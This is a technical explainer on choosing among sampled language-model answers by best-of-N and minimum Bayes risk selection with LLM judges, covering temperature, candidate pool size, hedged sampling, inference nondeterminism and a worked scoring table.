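# Best-of-N selection with a language-model judge and minimum Bayes risk

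## Choosing one answer from several: the basic ideas

A language model that answers the same question several times will usually give several different answers, some better than others. Best-of-N selection and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection are two rules for choosing which one to return. Under either rule, a program collects N answers to one prompt, scores each one, often with the help of a second language model, and returns the answer with the highest score. Best-of-N scores each answer on its own, while MBR scores each answer by comparing it with the others.

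The possible gain is large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each, and when it made 250 attempts at each problem, at least one succeeded on 56%. Automatic tests can often pick out the attempt that works in software, but most tasks have no such test. For those tasks, the usual ways of choosing did less well. Majority voting (returning the most common answer) and models trained to grade answers both stopped improving after several hundred samples, even though the samples included good answers that these methods missed.

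### From probabilities to text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these steps:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The system needs a decoding method to produce an answer from these probabilities. Three such methods are common.

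Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, and its result is called the greedy output. Because it never looks ahead, it can miss the most probable complete answer. Suppose an answer can begin with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4), and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, but there is an answer starting with B that has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

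Beam search reduces that risk by carrying forward several partial answers, say the ten most probable, and dropping the weakest at each step. But it still looks for probable answers, and probability is a poor guide to quality. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried beam search with ten beams on five Llama chat models. On average it did slightly worse than greedy decoding on both chat benchmarks, by half a percentage point of win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by 0.09 points out of ten on MT-Bench.

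Temperature sampling draws each token at random. The model first produces a raw score $z_i$ for every token $i$, and the temperature $\tau$ divides these scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to about 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 0.51 at temperature 2. Higher temperatures therefore give more varied answers, but also more bad ones. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why greedy decoding is often called "temperature 0".

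### Judges, reward models and best-of-N

Sampling N times gives a candidate pool of N answers, from which the system returns one. A common variant adds the greedy output to the random samples. An LLM judge or a reward model can then grade the candidates. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare answers. Prometheus-2-7B, the main judge in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, takes the task, a scoring rubric and a candidate, writes an explanation, and ends with a score from 1 to 5. A reward model is trained to output a single quality score for an answer, without an explanation.

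Either can serve for best-of-N. If $u(y)$ is the score of candidate $y$ and $H$ is the pool, the rule is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in H}u(y)$$

where $\arg\max$ means "the candidate for which this is largest". The whole burden falls on $u$, which has to recognise a good answer with nothing to hold it against.

Judging an answer without a reference is hard for people as well as models, just as marking an exam is much harder without an answer key. Wu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which LLM judges, including GPT-4, performed significantly worse without a human-written reference answer, and their scores agreed better with human ratings when they had one. Benchmarks have reference answers because someone wrote them beforehand, but a new question from a user doesn't come with one. If the system already had a correct answer, it could return that answer without having to select from several.

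### The minimum Bayes risk rule

MBR selection puts the model's own answers where the missing reference should be. Each sampled answer serves as a pseudo-reference, the judge compares every candidate with these pseudo-references, and the candidate with the highest average score wins. In symbols:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in H}\;\mathbb{E}_{y^*\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[u(y,y^*)\big]\;\approx\;\arg\max_{y\in H}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u\big(y,y^{(j)}\big)$$

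The utility $u(y,y^*)$ is the score that the judge gives candidate $y$ when comparing it with reference $y^*$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this utility over every answer the model could give, weighting each by its probability. Computing this average over all possible texts is infeasible, so the right-hand side replaces it with an average over N samples $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(N)}$, which serve as pseudo-references. The candidates are often these same samples, but they don't have to be.

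The name "minimum Bayes risk" comes from stating the rule in terms of loss instead of utility. A loss $L$ measures how bad one answer is when another is right. The risk of a candidate is its expected loss, and the rule picks the candidate with the least risk. Setting $L=-u$ makes this equivalent to picking the candidate with the highest expected utility. Best-of-N is a special case in which the utility doesn't depend on the reference, so every term in the sum equals $u(y)$, and so does the average.

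MBR treats agreement with other samples as a sign of quality. Ideally, it would average the utility over answers that competent people would write. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) explains that this human distribution is unknown, so MBR uses the model's distribution instead. Agreement is therefore a good sign of quality only if the model's distribution is close enough to the human one. MBR will tend to reject a mistake that appears in only one sample out of thirty, because the other twenty-nine give it little support. But if the model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, averaging will favour the wrong answer. The utility matters just as much, since an answer can only win on the kinds of similarity that the utility measures. Wu and colleagues stress that the utility must be a good proxy for human preferences if "high-consensus" is to mean "high-quality".

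### From decision theory to language-model judges

The idea is much older than language models. Statistical decision theory prescribes choosing the action with the lowest expected loss when the true state is uncertain. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) traces this rule to Bickel and Doksum's 1977 textbook on mathematical statistics. Goel and Byrne applied it to speech recognition in 2000, and Kumar and Byrne applied it to machine translation in 2004. The utilities used at the time were based on counting words. Word error rate measures how many words a transcript gets wrong, and BLEU measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference. The candidates were typically the most probable outputs found by a search.

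In 2020, Eikema and Aziz switched to drawing the answers as independent random samples from the model's own distribution, having observed that such samples resemble real data far better than beam search results do. Later work replaced word counting with neural metrics, which are networks that estimate how close two texts are in meaning. But Bertsch and colleagues report that selecting with one of these, the translation metric COMET, produced more errors in names and numbers because the metric was not sensitive to them.

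LLM judges are the latest of these utilities. Prometheus can judge an answer with or without a reference, so Wu and colleagues used it to test directly whether pseudo-references help. They drew 30 candidates per prompt at temperature 0.3 from each of five Llama models, then had Prometheus select an answer by best-of-N, without references, and by MBR, with the other candidates as references. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares each answer with one by GPT-4, best-of-N raised the win rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points compared with greedy decoding. MBR raised it by 3.6 points and beat best-of-N for all five models. Both methods used the same judge and candidates, so the comparison with other answers must account for the difference. The win rates depend on GPT-4o's grading, though the team also ran a human study to check it.

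### Majority voting as a special case

Many people have used MBR without the name. In self-consistency, a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, a model works through a problem several times and the system returns the most frequent final answer. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR with an exact-match utility:

$$u(y,y^*)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ and } y^* \text{ end in the same answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

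A candidate's average utility is then the share of samples that agree with it, so the most common answer has the highest average.

Suppose five samples answer a question with 10, 10, 17, 18 and 19. Under exact match, 10 wins with two votes out of five. If the question asks for an estimate, a near miss is worth something, so the utility could instead be minus the distance between two numbers. With this measure of agreement, 17 wins because it has the lowest average distance from the five samples, 3.4 compared with 4.8 for 10. For an essay or a piece of advice, where no two samples match word for word, only a graded utility can work, and an LLM judge supplies one.

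If the utility is exact match on the whole text and not just on the final answer, MBR favours the single most probable text, which is what beam search is designed to find. Searching for the most probable output is therefore a form of MBR with a utility that gives no credit for paraphrases.

The connection also explains why Wang and colleagues found in experiments that voting works better over random samples than over beam search outputs. A vote estimates how much probability the model assigns to each answer. Bertsch and colleagues point out that plain random samples, unlike beam search outputs, give an unbiased estimate of that probability.

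### How deterministic the greedy output is

On real servers, greedy decoding often gives different text for the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw.

The trouble starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changes in order to batching. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and several of its core routines, including matrix multiplication, add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. One user's result therefore depends on how busy the server is. The paper rejects the popular explanation that parallel processors finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable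 order, because the computation that yields the token probabilities gives exactly the same numbers whenever the server processes exactly the same set of requests. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then depends on different preceding text.

According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum, 1,000 runs of one prompt on the standard version of vLLM, a widely used serving program, produced 80 different texts. With routines whose order of addition did not depend on the batch, all 1,000 runs produced the same text, but more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same problem in SGLang, another serving program, and presents a deterministic mode for it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of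 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also alter greedy answers, most of all in reasoning models, where an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought. Even with a fixed random seed, Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response. A researcher who wants to compare the greedy output with a selected one should therefore store the greedy text, because a second request may not reproduce it.

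Users cannot request the greedy output from many of the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature setting unless they switch reasoning off, which is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Google has ignored the setting since Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, and plans for future generations to return an error. Claude Fable 5.1 already rejects any temperature other than the default, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*. A November 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Release notes* implies that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values.

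Best-of-N and MBR still work under these restrictions, because they need only several differing answers, which the default settings supply. But users of such a model can't control how varied the pool of answers is or use the greedy output as a baseline. Anyone who needs to do both can run an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, and set the temperature there.

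## Building the candidate pool

Best-of-N and MBR choose among answers the model has already produced, so selection helps only if the pool contains at least one answer better than a single attempt would give. The pool should also contain few bad answers, because judges make mistakes. Building a pool requires choosing the temperature and the number of candidates, and deciding whether to mix temperatures, block improbable tokens or include the greedy output.

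### Temperature, HOPE and RISK

Higher temperatures improve the best answer in a pool and worsen the worst one. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Life Gives You Samples*, measured both effects. They drew five answers to each prompt and compared the best and the worst of them with the greedy output. If $r$ is the quality score, $y_g$ the greedy output, $y^+$ the best sample and $y^-$ the worst, then

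$$\text{HOPE}=\frac{r(y^+)-r(y_g)}{r(y_g)},\qquad \text{RISK}=\frac{r(y^-)-r(y_g)}{r(y_g)}$$

HOPE is the relative gain from oracle selection, which always picks the best candidate by the reference measure. RISK is the relative loss from always picking the worst. Any real judge's result falls between the two.

The table gives results for Aya Expanse 8B, an open-weight multilingual model. The chat prompts come from m-ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests translated into several languages, and a reward model scored the answers. The mathematics score is the share of correct final answers, and the translation score is XCOMET, a metric that compares the model's translation with a human translation.

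| Task | HOPE at 0.3 | RISK at 0.3 | HOPE at 0.7 | RISK at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, English | +30.6% | −41.8% | +38.8% | −51.5% |
| Chat, other languages | +49.7% | −52.5% | +55.5% | −65.3% |
| Mathematics, English | +7.1% | −16.7% | +11.9% | −23.8% |
| Mathematics, other languages | +14.5% | −17.5% | +19.0% | −23.7% |
| Translation from English | not reported | not reported | +6.5% | −11.6% |

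The mathematics rows are the easiest to interpret. If greedy decoding solves 84% of the English problems, a HOPE of 11.9% means that at least one of the five samples is right on 94% of them, and a RISK of −23.8% means that all five are right on 64%.

The chat rows are harder to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If the greedy output scores 1.0, the best sample 1.4 and the worst 0.5, HOPE is 40% and RISK is −50%. Adding 1 to every score would halve both percentages without changing which answers are better. The chat figures therefore can't be compared with those for mathematics or translation, and part of the difference between English and the other languages may come from lower greedy scores in the denominator.

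Comparing two temperatures on the same task is safer. In English chat, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 increased HOPE by 8.2 points and worsened RISK by 9.7. In the other languages, HOPE rose by 5.9 points and RISK worsened by 12.8. Khairi and colleagues expect a model to tolerate high temperatures best on the kinds of input it was well trained on, and their results are consistent with this. The best of five English answers kept improving until the temperature was close to 1, but the best Japanese answer started to get worse at a lower temperature. The exact setting hardly mattered between 0.7 and 0.9, with average HOPE at 48% for 0.7, 47% for 0.8 and 45% for 0.9.

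HOPE assumes perfect selection, so it can't show which temperature suits a real judge. Wu and colleagues varied the temperature for Llama-2-70b with Prometheus as the judge. For both best-of-N and MBR, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose with temperature at first, then dropped quickly above 1.0 as the candidates got worse. Their main experiments used 0.3, so a somewhat higher temperature might have increased the gains they reported.

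### How many candidates

As a pool grows, each added sample does less to raise the chance that the pool contains a good answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of problems solved by at least one sample rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. On that pattern, going from 50 samples to 100 adds about as much as going from 5 to 10, but takes 50 extra samples instead of 5. According to the survey, a larger pool improves the final answer only if the candidates are varied and the selector is reliable.

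With an ordinary judge, the gains level off early. In tests by Wu and colleagues on Llama-2-70b, both best-of-N and MBR stopped improving at around 20 candidates. Khairi and colleagues tested pools of up to 40. When the same reward model picked and graded the answer, scores rose smoothly up to 40 candidates in every language tested. With realistic selectors and GPT-4o as the grader, the win rate rose and fell unevenly as the pool grew, and in some languages the selected answers did worse than the greedy output. In an earlier version of their paper, Khairi and colleagues reported little improvement beyond ten samples.

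A reward model was the most dependable selector for large pools in these tests. An LLM judge that read all the candidates together did better than the reward model with 5 to 15 samples and worse with more. Khairi and colleagues suggest that a reward model, which scores each answer separately, is less likely to make errors because of the other answers in the pool.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more benefit from large pools in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They drew 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers to each of 200 medical and 200 scientific questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at temperature 0.7. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, and a stronger model then graded the highest-scoring answer. The average gain over a single sampled answer grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40, and was positive in all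 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and pool size.

However, each question in that experiment came with a list of criteria for a good answer, which both the judge and the final grader used. The results are therefore better evidence of what a well-informed judge can do with 40 candidates than of what happens in ordinary chat, where no such list exists. They do suggest that the early plateau elsewhere comes from the judge rather than from a shortage of good answers.

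Larger pools also give a judge more chances to go wrong. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, systems that search for evidence and write up the results. Judges were less accurate when they had to pick one verified answer from among four to seven flawed ones than when they compared it with one flawed answer at a time. Some of that drop comes from the number of comparisons alone. If a judge prefers the good answer to any single bad one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the good answer beats all five bad ones in a pool of six only 59% of the time.

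### One temperature or several

The best temperature varies from question to question. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz measured this in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) for four open-weight models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures and graded them automatically. As the temperature rose, the success rate on nearly every question either fell from 100%, if the greedy output was right, or rose from zero to a single peak and then fell, if the greedy output was wrong.

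Mixing temperatures, which this seems to favour, leaves fewer samples for each temperature. Two questions might each have a 10% success rate at their own best temperature and no chance at the other's. Splitting 20 samples evenly between those temperatures gives each question ten useful attempts and a 65% chance of at least one success. If a temperature in between gives a 7% success rate on both questions, drawing all 20 samples there raises the chance to 77% for each. If it gives only 4%, the chance is 56%, and splitting is better. Orly and colleagues show that splitting wins in this setting only if the best temperatures give more than about twice the success rate of the temperature in between.

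In their data, the success rates overlapped too much for mixing temperatures to help much. The best possible mix beat every fixed temperature by about 10% at some pool sizes, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose the single temperature separately for each pool size. An even spread over the whole temperature range did only slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature, so the even spread is a reasonable choice for someone with no data to tune on.

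The best temperature depends on the pool size because pools of different sizes are sensitive to different questions. Another sample rarely helps on a question that the model nearly always solves or almost never solves. The formula that Orly and colleagues derive implies that a pool of 5 is most sensitive to questions with a single-attempt success rate between about 3% and 47%. For a pool of 100, the range is about 0.2% to 3%, and those harder questions often have a different best temperature.

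All these figures are pass@K, which counts a question as solved if any of its K samples is right. No judge had to pick the right sample, so wrong ones did no harm. A judge that makes mistakes will sometimes pick a wrong one, so the best temperature for selection with a judge is probably lower than the best one for pass@K.

### Pruning improbable tokens

An alternative to lowering the temperature is min-p sampling, which removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with the fraction set to 10%. If the top token has probability 0.8, only tokens of at least 0.08 remain. If the top token has probability 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.005 and many more tokens remain. Min-p therefore allows more variety where the model spreads probability over many tokens.

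An older method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen total. At high temperatures the probabilities become so even that this group can include very unlikely tokens, as *Top-H Decoding* (2025) explains. Min-p reduces that problem, but it uses only the top token's probability, and two distributions can share that probability while spreading the rest very differently.

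Khairi and colleagues tried min-p with a fraction of 20% on pools of five that included the greedy output. For Aya Expanse on multilingual chat, it increased the gain over greedy decoding from 5.1 to 12.4 points when a reward model chose the answer, and from 13.1 to 17.3 points when an LLM judge read all five answers together. In translation, the gains rose only slightly, from 1.1 to 1.2 XCOMET points with the reward model and from 0.4 to 0.8 with the judge.

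*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes the general case for min-p. In a new study with human raters, min-p beat basic and top-p sampling mainly at settings, such as high temperatures, where every method produced worse and less varied text than at temperature 1. Someone free to choose the temperature would avoid those settings. The finding may be compatible with that of Khairi and colleagues, who measured the answer a selector picked from five candidates, whereas the raters compared sampling methods directly. Removing one terrible candidate could matter more when a selector is choosing. But the large chat gains come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, so min-p is worth testing and isn't yet a safe default.

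### Adding the greedy output

Hedged sampling adds the greedy output to the pool of random samples. In tests by Khairi and colleagues, the greedy output was at least as good as the average random sample, so the judge has a solid answer to choose when the random samples are poor.

They tested the idea on Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen3 8B in English and six other languages, with 250 m-ArenaHard prompts per language and five answers in every pool. Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model, served as the judge for MBR, and GPT-4o then compared the selected answer with the greedy output. The gain is the percentage of prompts on which the selected answer won minus the percentage on which it lost.

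There were four kinds of pool, with five answers each. The plain pool had five samples at temperature 0.7, and the hedged pool had four such samples plus the greedy output. The random-temperature pool had one answer at each of five different temperatures drawn from 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The fourth kind was the same, except that the greedy output replaced one answer. The approximate gains below are averages over the two models, calculated from the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

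| Pool of five | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.7 | +5 | +6 |
| Four at 0.7 plus greedy | +7 | +8 |
| Random temperatures | +14 | +8 |
| Random temperatures, one replaced by greedy | +10 | +6 |

In the six other languages, hedging the plain pool added 1.73 points. Khairi and colleagues call this the largest improvement over a single temperature in those languages and recommend hedging because of it. But for each language and model, the standard error of the gain was 5 to 6 points, much larger than the effect of hedging. Averaging over six languages and two models would cut it to about 1.7 if the errors were independent, and the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 2.4. The true uncertainty could be smaller, because both pools used the same prompts and were compared with the same greedy output, or larger, because the prompts in different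 languages are translations of one another. Khairi and colleagues describe the results as significant for most languages, but only nine of their 56 confidence intervals lie clearly above zero. The earlier version of their paper reported a benefit from hedging of 2.2 points in these languages and 2.4 in English.

The random-temperature pool is not a clean control for hedging because it usually contains the greedy output already. Each pool uses five of six possible temperatures, one of which is 0, so the greedy output is present five times in six. The 8.8-point advantage over the plain pool in English could therefore come from the mixed temperatures, the greedy output, or both. Replacing one of the pool's answers with the greedy output lowered the gain, and where the pool already had that output, a second copy may have replaced a different answer. A fair test of mixing temperatures would draw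 only from the five above zero.

With hedging, the judge returned the greedy output on about 35% of prompts. Each of these comparisons should be a tie, since GPT-4o was comparing a text with itself. Hedging therefore removes some losses and some wins, and it helps only if it removes more losses than wins.

The evidence that hedging helps is weak, but so is the case against it. Hedging takes up one place in the candidate pool and guarantees that the judge can return the answer the user would have received without selection.

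### Varying the prompt or the model

Sampling 30 answers is of little use if they are all the same. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) counted the distinct answers in pools of 30 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards answers with a single score, gave only 1.33 distinct answers per pool. Before that training, the model gave 4.04, but many were worthless, and the best answer in each pool scored 0.423 on average, compared with 0.728 after training. A training method that rewards variety gave 3.33 distinct answers and a best score of 0.832. In a separate run, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 improved the best score by only about 0.02 with either training method.

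Rewording the prompt can produce variety that raising the temperature doesn't. Heineman, Dou and Xu (2024), in *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt*, found that samples from one prompt scatter around the same most probable text as the temperature rises, while samples from differently worded prompts centre on different texts. They built pools of 100 candidates and selected by MBR, using trained quality metrics instead of an LLM judge. They sampled mostly from the prompts that had most often produced the best output on separate data. Compared with a single prompt, this raised the text simplification score from 74.7 to 79.1 and the translation score from 88.9 to 90.4.

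Weak prompts do more harm in a small pool. When Heineman and colleagues drew ten candidates from ten randomly chosen prompts, the simplification score fell from 61.3 to 60.0 and the share of programming problems solved fell from 41.6% to 39.6%, although translation improved slightly. When they instead chose ten prompts that had performed well in the past and differed from one another, the simplification score rose to 66.1.

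Reasoning in several languages and combining models can also vary a pool, but so far both have been tested for variety and not for the quality of the selected answer. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that having a model reason in several languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at 2.0. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), splitting the same number of answers between the two most diverse models lowered the diversity score from 47.0% to 45.6% on one collection of open questions. Using the best model for each question raised the score to 59.6%, but that requires knowing in advance which model will be best.

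Another option is to draw a large pool and keep a varied part of it. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma-2-9B-Instruct generated 100 samples at temperature 1.2 for each of 100 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. Ten ordinary samples included a correct solution 73.5% of the time, compared with 77.7% for ten chosen for variety and 88.9% for all 100. Keeping only ten leaves the judge fewer answers to evaluate, but the model still has to generate all 100.

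Thinning a pool in this way can spoil MBR because MBR relies on agreement between samples, and keeping only one answer of each kind removes that agreement. The solution is to separate the answers that may be returned (the hypothesis set) from the answers that serve as pseudo-references (the evidence set). The program can then thin the hypothesis set for variety and leave the evidence set as a plain random sample.

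### A starting recipe

These settings are a reasonable first attempt for chat and similar tasks:

1. Draw four samples at temperature 0.7 and add the greedy output. Khairi and colleagues suggest starting between 0.7 and 0.9, and the lower end is safer for languages in which the model is weaker. If the provider fixes the temperature, draw five samples at the default setting.
2. Read the pools for a few dozen prompts. If the answers are nearly identical, try several prompt wordings that each work well on their own before going above temperature 1.0.
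3. Increase the pool to 10 and then 20, and stop when the quality of the selected answer stops improving. Larger pools make sense mainly when the judge has a marking scheme or another strong way to recognise a good answer.
4. Test min-p and mixed temperatures separately, with everything else unchanged.
5. Use enough prompts to see the difference. With 250 prompts the standard error in the hedging experiment was about 6 points, and 1,000 prompts would reduce it to about 3. Comparing both pools on the same prompts, against the same stored greedy outputs, removes some of the remaining noise.

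## Computing the minimum Bayes risk choice with a judge, step by step

MBR selection builds a table of scores from the candidate pool, with one row per candidate and one column per pseudo-reference. The arithmetic is easy, but several small decisions about how to fill in and read the table can change which answer is selected.

### The procedure

1. Draw the answers for the pool and, for hedged sampling, add the greedy output.
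2. Give the judge the user's prompt, one candidate and one pseudo-reference, and record the score. Repeat this for every pairing.
3. Average the scores in each candidate's row.
4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

Each prompt contains only two answers, so a pool of thirty long answers doesn't exceed the judge's context window.

### What the judge reads and returns

For MBR, Wu and colleagues gave Prometheus-2-7B a reference as well as the user's prompt, a rubric and a candidate. They used the same rubric for every prompt. It defines whole-number scores from 1 to 5 and covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. An answer with some useful information but major flaws earns a 2, a mostly helpful answer with minor flaws a 3, and an excellent answer a 5. They suspect a rubric written for each question would work better, but left that to future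 work.

They also used ordinary Llama-3 chat models as judges, with a different prompt. They asked for a score from 1 to 10, described the reference as the best possible answer from a human expert, and said that a good answer should share its content and style. Khairi and colleagues use the same scale and nearly the same wording for their cross-lingual variant, in which some pseudo-references are in another language. They add that the expert might not speak the target language, so the candidate doesn't have to match the language of the reference. They don't print their prompt for same-language MBR.

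The reference is another sample from the same model and may be worse than the candidate, so these prompts are wrong to call it an "expert answer". If the judge treats the reference as correct, it will mark down a correct candidate for disagreeing with a wrong reference. The prompt could instead describe the reference as another attempt at the question that may contain mistakes.

### A worked example

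Suppose a pool contains the greedy output G and four random samples, A to D. The judge scores from 1 to 5, and the program leaves out comparisons of an answer with itself. These invented scores show each candidate's marks against the other four answers:

| Candidate | Against G | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.50 |
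| A | 4 | – | 5 | 4 | 2 | **3.75** |
| B | 4 | 4 | – | 3 | 2 | 3.25 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | – | 2 | 3.00 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | – | 2.25 |

A wins by a quarter of a point because of a single judgement. A and G each score 4 against the other, 4 against C and 2 against D. They differ only against B, where A gets 5 and G gets 4. If the judge had given A a 4 there, both would average 3.50, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first candidate in the list would return G.

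D looks like a poor answer, but using it as a pseudo-reference doesn't change how the other four candidates rank. They all score 2 against it, so it adds the same amount to each of their totals. A bad pseudo-reference distorts the choice only when some candidates score higher against it than others.

### Self-comparison and the direction of the score

Wu and colleagues write that they compare each candidate with all the others, but their algorithm averages over all N answers, including the candidate itself. Khairi and colleagues count N² comparisons for N answers, which implies that they too compare each answer with itself.

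Including each answer's comparison with itself doesn't change which answer wins if all of these self-comparisons get the same score. With a 5 in each empty cell of the table, A still leads G by 4.0 to 3.8. Word-overlap metrics give equal scores here because any text matches itself perfectly. An LLM judge, however, might give a mediocre answer a 4 even when the reference is identical. If A scored 4 against itself and G scored 5, both would average 3.8. Agreement is perfect in a self-comparison, so any difference between two such scores must come from the judge's scoring of quality or from noise. Including self-comparisons therefore adds a small best-of-N component to MBR, with a weight of 1/N.

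A program that skips self-comparisons should identify them by position in the pool, not by matching text. Two separate samples with identical text are evidence that the model tends to give that answer, so each should count as a pseudo-reference for the other.

The scores also depend on which answer is the candidate and which is the reference. In the example, A gets 5 against B, but B gets only 4 against A. A consistent judge could give both scores if A contained everything in B plus one more useful point, because only B would be missing something. MBR averages each row, which contains one answer's scores as the candidate. A program that averaged the columns by mistake would return B, whose column averages 3.75, compared with 3.50 for A's.

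One can also use both directions. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) tested this on 12 translation tasks with 256 candidates per sentence, varying the weight on the reverse scores. More weight made the results worse when the utility was BLEU or chrF, a similar metric that counts shared runs of characters, and mostly worse with COMET. Moderate extra weight helped with BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. These results are for automatic metrics, so the right weight for an LLM judge is still unknown. In the worked example, averaging both directions keeps A first at 3.63 but moves B (3.50) ahead of G (3.38).

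### Separate hypothesis and evidence sets

The hypothesis set should contain only answers worth returning. The evidence set, which supplies the pseudo-references, should represent the full range of answers the model would give. If the two sets share no answers, the judge compares every candidate with the same pseudo-references and never compares a candidate with itself.

Khairi and colleagues enlarged the evidence set by keeping the same five candidates and drawing three more answers in the same language to serve only as pseudo-references. The average gain over greedy decoding rose from 7.7 to 10.1 points, and extra answers in English or Chinese did better still. But the gain for Qwen3 8B outside English fell from 8.1 to 6.1 points. The standard errors in these experiments are large, so an average improvement of 2.4 points is weak evidence that the larger set helps.

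*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect more clearly in a much larger translation experiment, which kept 256 candidates per sentence and changed only the number of pseudo-references. With BLEU as the utility and four pseudo-references, the selected German translations scored 21.5 BLEU, worse than the 23.2 of a baseline without MBR. The score rose to 23.5 with 32 pseudo-references and 24.1 with 256. With only four pseudo-references, the winner among 256 candidates can easily be one that happens to share words with those four. With COMET as the utility, four pseudo-references gave most of the gain, raising the COMET score from 75.1 to 82.3, while 256 raised it only to 83.1.

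### The greedy output as a pseudo-reference

In the experiments of Khairi and colleagues, the greedy output was a candidate and, judging by the N² comparisons, also a pseudo-reference. MBR's average is supposed to estimate expected utility over the model's random answers, and the greedy output isn't a random answer. Suppose one of the N pseudo-references is the greedy output $y_g$ and the others are random samples. If $U(y)$ is the expected utility of candidate $y$, the average will on expectation equal

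$$\frac{1}{N}\,u(y,y_g)+\frac{N-1}{N}\,U(y)$$

In a pool of five, the greedy output has a fifth of the vote, even if the model would rarely sample anything like it. This tilts the choice towards candidates that resemble the greedy output, though less so as the pool grows. When the program leaves out self-comparisons, the greedy output gets no vote from its own column, so the tilt doesn't directly favour it.

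A general correction for pseudo-references from the wrong distribution is to weight them. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, give pseudo-reference $y_j$ a weight

$$w_j\propto\frac{p_R(y_j\mid x)}{p(y_j\mid x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_j,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution that produced the samples and $p_R$ is the one they should represent. The fraction could, for example, make samples drawn at temperature 0.3 represent samples drawn at temperature 1. $R$ is the score from a reward model, and a smaller $\beta$ increases that score's influence.

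The fraction can't properly weight the greedy output, because no random draw produced it. The simplest solution is to keep the greedy output in the hypothesis set and remove it from the evidence set. In the worked example, this means deleting the column for G. A then averages 3.67 and still beats G, which stays at 3.50.

### Ties and score probabilities

Whole-number scores make ties likely. With four pseudo-references and a scale from 1 to 5, a row total must be a whole number from 4 to 20, so only 17 averages are possible. Good answers from the same model will often have averages among the top few.

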